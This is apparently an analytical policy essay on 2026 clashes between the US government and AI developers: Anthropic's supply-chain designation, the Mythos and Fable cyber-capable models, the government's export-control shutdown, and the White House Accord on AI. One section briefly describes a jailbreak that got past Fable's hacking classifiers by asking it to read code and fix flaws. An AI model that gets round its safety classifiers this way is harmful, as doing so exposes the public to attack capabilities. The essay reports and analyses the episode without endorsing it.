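Under the ruling, the more reliably an AI developer can enforce a limit on use, the stronger the government's case for designating the developer. A restriction that exists only in a contract is easy to break because the developer cannot see what happens on a classified network. Developers can instead train the restriction into the model, which works without monitoring, but the majority's reasoning makes that grounds for exclusion.

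Trump appointed both judges in the majority, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) points out. But another Republican president, George H. W. Bush, appointed Henderson, so the split was not simply partisan.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same panel or the full court. It complained that the ruling "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). A group of Catholic theologians and former security officials, including former defence secretary and CIA director Leon Panetta, supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026).

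Full courts rarely rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear this one, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, though the dissent and the conflict with Lin's findings also make a rehearing more likely than usual. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, and contractors still have to treat the § 4713 designation as binding.

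### Whether a supplier should limit lawful uses

Voters can replace a president and Congress can stop funding a weapon, but the public has no similar control over Anthropic's leaders. In the government's view, a company that forbids a lawful operation is therefore helping to set military policy without having been elected to do so. Even if Anthropic's two limits seem reasonable, another supplier's might not. Elon Musk has said that in 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. If suppliers in general can limit lawful uses, a country's defence may come to depend on the opinions of several company leaders.

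Commanders also need to know in advance what their equipment will do. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to phone the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. That would be unworkable in an attack that lasts minutes. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

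These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from somebody else. Anthropic never denied the Pentagon's right to do so, and Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The designation needs a further justification, and the best one is that Claude is built into other companies' products, so cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not remove it from military systems. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memo.

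The argument against the government is that only a few people made the decision and that they could do a lot of harm. Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment before anyone had written the risk assessment, which their own negotiator then wrote. Anthropic could afford months of litigation, but a smaller supplier might have given in by Friday afternoon. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI warned that experts would stop speaking openly about the technology's dangers.

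A supplier's refusal also matters more when the use is secret, because the public cannot object to a surveillance programme it doesn't know about, while a supplier may learn during contract negotiations what the customer wants permission to do. AI could also replace some of the soldiers and civil servants who might have refused an order.

"Lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. US agencies have bought Americans' location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. An analyst can use such records to study a few people, but an AI system could combine them into profiles of millions, perhaps without breaking any law. The main American safeguard on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. The executive's own lawyers usually decide what counts as lawful, and a court may never review their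 decisions on classified programmes.

There is a good case that Congress, rather than Anthropic, should close these gaps, because a statute would bind the military whichever model it used, and voters could hold legislators to account for it. But that does not justify punishing a company that declines to help in the meantime. It is reasonable for the government to insist on its own terms when it buys, and for Anthropic to refuse to sell on them. Hegseth's attempt to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic at all is the hardest thing to defend, and his own lawyers did not try to justify it.

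### What the rivals signed

The Pentagon found other suppliers. xAI had accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work shortly before the deadline. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic and later published parts of it. The published terms let the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but bar the models from independently controlling autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a sentence against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

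OpenAI won limits on paper in the same two areas as Anthropic, but the weapons clause adds little to the department's existing rules, and the word "intentional" leaves room for surveillance that collects Americans' data by accident. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the technical "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer, but outsiders have no way to test the safeguards on a classified network.

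Google's Gemini is also going onto classified networks. Hegseth's January order requires the "any lawful use" term in every AI contract, so Google has presumably accepted some version of it. According to MeriTalk, Michael said in June 2026 that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic and that the new systems were causing minimal disruption. He had reason to make the change sound easy, but Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the military of capable AI for long.

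A designation can weaken the check that developers' refusals place on military use, even if the designated company never gives in, because it can make other developers less likely to refuse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four developers can do the job and each has a 70% chance of refusing, independently of the others. All four refuse 24% of the time (0.7⁴), so the military finds a willing supplier in about three cases out of four. If punishing the first developer cuts the other three's chance of refusing to 40%, the probability that all four refuse drops to about 4% (0.7 × 0.4³).

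A developer's refusal has more force when no competitor can match its model. In April, weeks after the designations, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with unusual skill in cybersecurity, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. Such a technical lead rarely lasts long, and officials have other ways to pressure a developer, such as the export-control order of June 2026.

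Developers would also be harder to replace if they refused together. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic while their employers supplied the models that replaced Claude. If enough of them had threatened to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, their companies might have held out for stricter terms. Even then, the Pentagon could have turned to an open-weight model.

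## Mythos and Fable: who may use the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert, and gave access to only about 50 organisations. In June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using its successor, Mythos 5, and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. Anthropic then switched off both models for every customer. The company and the government disagreed about who should choose the users, though both thought some people should not have these abilities.

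### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's developers do not know about. Within weeks it found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine that ran it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. The maintainers fixed all of these flaws, which shows that at least these examples were real.

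Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, a restricted release of the model for defenders, and did not plan a general release. The project's eleven named partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

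On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The main criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was that a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet its security requirements.

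This is a sensible way to protect the most people while giving access to the fewest users, but it favours large organisations. A small water company could not meet the 100 million threshold, however poor its defences, and would have to wait for its software suppliers to fix their products. Anthropic acknowledged that its first group had included few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need such tools eventually.

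Some of the chosen companies also gained a commercial advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners. Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic. All of them write or run software that many people depend on, so Anthropic had good reasons to pick them. But their competitors had no outside body to appeal to if Anthropic turned them down.

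### Eighteen days in June

The government was already involved in choosing the users. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Some news accounts named SK Telecom, which denied any such link. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects US military networks, was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

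Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model, went only to Glasswing partners. Fable has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block what looks like hacking.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day.

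On Friday the administration told Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

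Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of "trusted" US organisations, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the order. Fable 5 returned the next day. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
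- It will quickly tell them about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Much of this extended testing that Anthropic already did with the government. In his withdrawal letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick described a broader promise by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. Anthropic also said it was still coordinating with officials on which other Glasswing partners would get Mythos 5 back. The government had given up formal control over the list of users but kept a good deal of control in practice.

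### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, describes the technique as essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Officials had given the company only verbal evidence, and the letter did not explain their specific concern.

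Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even its small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the order kept very little from an attacker who could use Kimi instead.

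David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, defended the order. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that he claimed officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and issued the order reluctantly after Amodei refused. Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. Sacks denied that the order was connected to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

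These accounts are partly compatible. Amodei argued on the phone that the jailbreak was narrow, and officials may well have heard that as a refusal. Anthropic has the better evidence on the technical point, because it named the models it tested and what they could do, while the department published nothing comparable, but Anthropic was judging its own product. Officials could also reasonably worry about more than this one technique. Only Fable's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's abilities, so a narrow jailbreak may be a warning of broader ones, and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of those abilities.

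Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model, and that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. But Anthropic says researchers from the center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The researchers may have reached that view only after the order. Unless the department publishes the assessment it relied on, outsiders cannot tell whether its experts supported the shutdown.

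Another possible reason is that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, according to a Semafor report that Nolan cites. Such use would have been a much better reason for haste, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter with it.

Amazon's part is also hard to interpret. It competes with Anthropic, but it had also invested at least $13 billion in the company and resells Claude, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models, and one of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable. None of this suggests a plot to harm Anthropic. The episode shows how much access to officials can matter, since an independent researcher who found the same jailbreak could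 have reported it to Anthropic but would probably not have reached the Treasury secretary the same day.

### A private letter and no hearing

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in its breadth, covering every foreign national in the world.

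The legal basis was weak, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues. One of the rules Lutnick cited, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence users from specified countries, such as Russia and China. His order applied equally to people outside that group, such as a Canadian accountant, and he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served.

It is also doubtful that letting someone use a chatbot counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" doctrine, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only answers to prompts, not the model's weights or code. The department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It also exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the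 doctrine, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The department's best reply would be to point to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another company's model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. Distillation does let some of a model's abilities leak out, but so does reverse-engineering object code, which the rules allow.

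Lutnick's other authority, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), permits interim controls on emerging technology. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) to ask whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem. Kessler told the House committee a month later that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order, and that "is-informed" letters do not require such a review.

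Before the order, Anthropic could respond only in a series of phone calls. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, probably before any judge could rule on it, so the department still has a power that no court has tested.

If a jailbreak really gave anyone with an account the full abilities of Mythos, a month's delay for legal argument could allow great harm, so there is a case for acting first and holding a hearing later. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An emergency order could meet that standard if the government had to show its evidence to an independent reviewer within a few days. Instead, Anthropic had to negotiate an end to the order with the officials who had issued it, while earning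 nothing from its best models.

### GPT-5.6 and "picking the customers"

Less than two weeks after the shutdown, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

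The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that it had "shared" their participation with the government, but Altman told staff in a memo quoted by The Decoder that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not such severe limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Commerce Department approved a wider release after more testing, and the public got the model on 9 July.

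Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." The distinction is useful because officials can use the same test to establish whether any developer's model is dangerous. Choosing customers also requires them to judge who deserves an advantage, and they can do that for reasons they never state.

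The same objection applies to companies, however. Anthropic picked Glasswing's first partners, and it could favour investors or large customers just as a government could favour political allies. Officials may know things a company doesn't, such as a foreign firm's links to an intelligence service, and they answer indirectly to voters. But a customer that Anthropic rejects can look for another developer, whereas the government could block access to every American one.

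The request to OpenAI is some evidence that the administration was not simply punishing Anthropic. An unnamed source told Axios that officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. But OpenAI discussed its plans with officials for a month and received a request, while Anthropic, which had also worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards, received an order that took effect immediately.

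### How the government reviews models now

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), to create a regular review process. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order creates no mandatory licensing.

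Officials finished the details in early August and did not publish them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of them from sources and press reports. The process covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though officials have not clearly defined either condition. A company submits a nearly finished model, and officials from several parts of the administration review it. During the review, the company has to limit its own employees' access to the model, which would extend government oversight to the use of unreleased models inside companies. The process appears to exclude open-weight models. The list of trusted partners is secret.

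Participation is voluntary, but companies have reason to doubt that they can refuse. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned in testimony that his bureau could restrict the spread of a model if its developer skipped the order's process. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime". Under a licensing law, a company would at least have published criteria and could challenge a refusal in court.

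### Narrow and broad access

A restricted release can last for a few days or indefinitely, and in 2026 three developers made different choices.

| Model | Restricted release began | Who chose the first users | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Anthropic, with some government consultation | None; the safeguarded Fable 5 followed on 9 June |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | OpenAI, with government approval of each customer | 9 July |
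| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Google, through its Fairwind programme | 13 October |

Google gave Gemini 4 Argon first to vetted cybersecurity defenders and said it would use their feedback to strengthen the safeguards. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that the model had already found a critical flaw that earlier frontier models had missed in software used by hospitals worldwide. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that only approved teams could use the model and that partners could not resell or share their access. Google was also taking part in the government's voluntary process. Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

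The argument for narrow access is that finding a flaw helps whoever finds it first. If defenders get the model first, they can fix flaws in their software before attackers exploit them. The value of this head start depends on how long it lasts and how many flaws defenders fix in that time.

Anthropic's lead may not last long. On 2 June it expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. 24 days later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. That is only one benchmark, and OpenAI released its model with safeguards, while Anthropic was most worried about developers that would release such models without them. But open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only about four months, so defenders probably had only months to prepare.

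Many of the flaws remained open during that time. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 97 of the flaws (6%), according to its public dashboard figures, reproduced in Openwall (2026). That was only six weeks after the launch, and volunteers maintain many of these projects. Maintainers may have fixed a larger share since then.

Later progress is hard to measure. VulnCheck, a security firm, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws after five months and found that it still covered only a small fraction of the findings and its data did not reconcile. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. The ledger also leaves out most of what partners fixed in their own products. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times its usual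 number of patches, according to Anthropic, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before.

So the head start seems to have helped companies that could already afford large security teams more than it helped the volunteers whose code those companies depend on. Anthropic recognised that checking and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck, but it gave only $4 million in donations, compared with $100 million in credits, though partners could also use the model to write patches. Giving maintainers more money would probably have made the restriction more useful than adding partners would have.

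Broad access spreads these benefits more fairly. British hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 before the June shutdown, according to Al Carns, a member of parliament. Broad access also lets many more people discover a model's faults, as Amazon's researchers did within days. And if one model is withheld, criminals can still use others. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine", meaning to lock its data as an extortionist would.

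Still, a model that turns an amateur into a capable attacker is more dangerous than one that speeds up an expert, and a developer cannot undo the damage by withdrawing the model later. Restricting access at first is reasonable for the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and did not release it to anyone.

A harder problem is that a restriction can benefit those who control it. Anthropic and its partners know about thousands of unfixed flaws. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the agency breaks into foreign computers as part of its work, so it has its own reasons for wanting few foreigners to have a tool that would help them keep it out. An official who approves customers one by one can reward a friendly company without mentioning politics. There is no public evidence that anyone did so with GPT-5.6, but OpenAI's announcement named none of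 the 20 or so companies, so outsiders could not check. In the extreme case, exclusive access to much stronger models could help a small group seize power.

A time limit reduces this danger, because an advantage that lasts 13 days is worth much less than one that lasts a year. A developer can also restrict the dangerous abilities instead of the whole model. Fable does this by blocking requests that look like hacking, which hinders some honest users. After the June order, Anthropic trained a classifier that stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

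Security professionals who need those abilities can apply for them. In October Anthropic expanded its verification programme into three tiers of access and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. The newest version is available to vetted security teams and life scientists who apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Taking applications is fairer than inviting users, since a small hospital's security team can at least ask. Anthropic still decides who qualifies, and favouritism by the company or the government would be much harder to hide if an independent body heard appeals from rejected applicants.

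## The White House Accord: companies and officials writing the rules

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the company leaders had drafted the agreement's principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The same day, one senator blocked an AI safety bill. Both events bear on whether AI developers have captured the institutions meant to regulate them or only influence those institutions, as most industries do.

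### Four layers of control

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence uses Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Zuckerberg signed it along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

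Infosecurity Magazine sets out the four layers that each company should establish:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
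- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and oversees repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open whether to "codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

These promises are useful. The first layer applies during training, so it covers models that a company has not released. Outside auditors could also find faults that a developer's own staff miss or prefer not to report.

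But the auditors report to the company, and no public body has a right to see their findings. The accord sets no penalties. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore choose who audits it, and an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other. Musk described it as "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than companies assessing only their own work, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). However, the published terms give no company the right to inspect another.

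The fourth layer depends on who chooses the directors. Musk can replace every director of SpaceX, xAI's parent company, so a committee that displeased him might not last long. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to a foundation, and the attorneys general's conditions already allow it to halt a release. In Bovens's terms, the accord gives each company an internal forum but no forum that has to answer to the public.

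A company that broke its promises might still face legal trouble. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a false public commitment as a deceptive business practice, and investors can sometimes sue over misleading statements. But either would first have to find out that the company had broken a promise.

The administration had considered a stronger arrangement. In July, Bloomberg reported that officials were discussing a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). American stockbrokers fund FINRA, a private body that can inspect, fine and expel them under the supervision of a federal agency. The accord lets the industry write standards, as FINRA does, but gives no one those powers. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee on AI safety, but did not say who would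 join it or what it could do.

### The Senate bills

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried on 29 September to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, attributes this account to Warner's office. Senators never voted on the bill, so the failed request does not show that most of them opposed it.

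The accord probably did not cause the bill's failure. That morning, before the White House meeting, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported that the talks were stuck. Cruz did not reject all AI legislation, as he was backing a different bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Warner thought that bill relied too much on reporting incidents after they happened, according to Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*.

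Two weeks earlier, Republican Senator Rand Paul had blocked a bill by fellow Republican John Kennedy that would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models and let companies decide when to use it. Paul argued that the requirement could reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul has long opposed many kinds of regulation, so his objection can be explained without lobbying.

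### How capture works

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic economic account, argues that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. An industry wants things only a government can provide, such as subsidies, fixed prices and barriers to new competitors, and politicians want votes and money. The exchange works because the benefits go to a few companies while the costs are spread across many people. If a rule brings one company $500 million and costs 100 million households $5 each, the company will hire lobbyists, but hardly any household will read the bill.

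Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Farmers who owned trucks wanted high limits, and railways wanted low ones to reduce competition from trucks. Limits were higher in states with more farm trucks, and in states where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. States with better roads also set higher limits, as a regulator concerned only with road damage would have done.

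For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how AI companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping which problems officials work on, and 13 mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. These numbers reflect the experts' concerns and don't measure how much any method changes policy.

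Staff who move between industry and government can bring an industry's assumptions with them, even if nobody asks for a favour. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, served as the White House's AI czar and continued to advise Trump after leaving that post. ArcaMax lists him among the headline guests at an invitation-only forum in Washington, along with OpenAI's chief operating officer. One of the organisers said the forum existed to end the "Cold War between Silicon Valley and the Hill". Officials who share a social circle with executives may come to share their views on AI policy. But a government that hired nobody from the industry would understand the technology poorly.

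Senate staff may use three ordinary chatbots but not AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026). The Senate's security office has not approved agents, apparently because they could expose confidential data. Senators are therefore writing rules for tools that their staff cannot try at work, and have to rely more on what developers tell them. Like the uninformed board in Aghion and Tirole's model, they may end up approving what developers propose.

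### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the November 2026 elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest early one, Leading the Future, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman. It supports one national framework instead of separate state laws. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

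The industry's money went to both sides of the debate over state regulation, though far more of it came from opponents. Some of these groups are also linked to nonprofits that campaign on AI. Brad Carson, a former congressman who helped start Public First, was president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which has published coalition letters calling for binding standards.

A super PAC can influence politicians before anyone votes. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Other legislators could see that sponsoring such a law might bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

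The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Leading the Future supports candidates from both parties, and the national swing was so large that it is hard to tell whether the group's money decided any particular race. The election also gave politicians a reason to resist the industry. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice. Stigler's theory works best for issues the public ignores, and AI is no longer one of them.

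### A stricter test

A rule can benefit an industry and still be good for the public, so showing who gained from it does not prove regulatory capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture as what happens when an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly or consistently diverts regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove it, a critic must say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute, and then show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted. The critic must also show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused a good part of the move.

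They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where regulation still helps but less than it should. Capture can tighten rules against newcomers, but it can also loosen rules, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture.

Trump's executive order of June 2026, which created the voluntary review of new models, meets part of this test. A draft that Politico published on 22 May gave the government 90 days with a model, but the signed order allows up to 30. Craig McDonogh, who runs an advisory firm, said that Trump delayed signing after objections from industry, including from Sacks (PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). If he is right, policy moved towards the industry's wishes soon after the industry objected. It is less clear that the change harmed the public. Testers would find more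 in 90 days, but a longer wait would also delay useful models, and fewer companies might have volunteered.

The framework for those reviews is harder to judge because it is unpublished. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic saw a draft and sent back edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). Regulators routinely ask companies to comment on draft rules, but they normally publish both the draft and the comments. Here, outsiders cannot tell whether the three companies corrected technical errors or removed obligations. Five Democratic senators asked for details in August, and in September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release the text.

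The industry's role in the accord is obvious, but the harm to the public depends on what would have happened without it. No federal law required outside audits before the accord, so it may have improved matters slightly. It would count as capture if the companies had used it to prevent stricter rules, and stricter proposals existed. A House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have required two outside audits a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). It would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. The trade group NetChoice objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime", which it said could put trade secrets at risk (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Roll Call, 2026).

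A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and have the Government Accountability Office check every year whether auditors remain independent of the industry, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. That check addresses the accord's main weakness. Trahan was still rewriting the bill in November, so the accord had not ended efforts to legislate. This assessment would change if messages showed a signatory offering legislators the accord as a reason to drop the bill, but none have become public.

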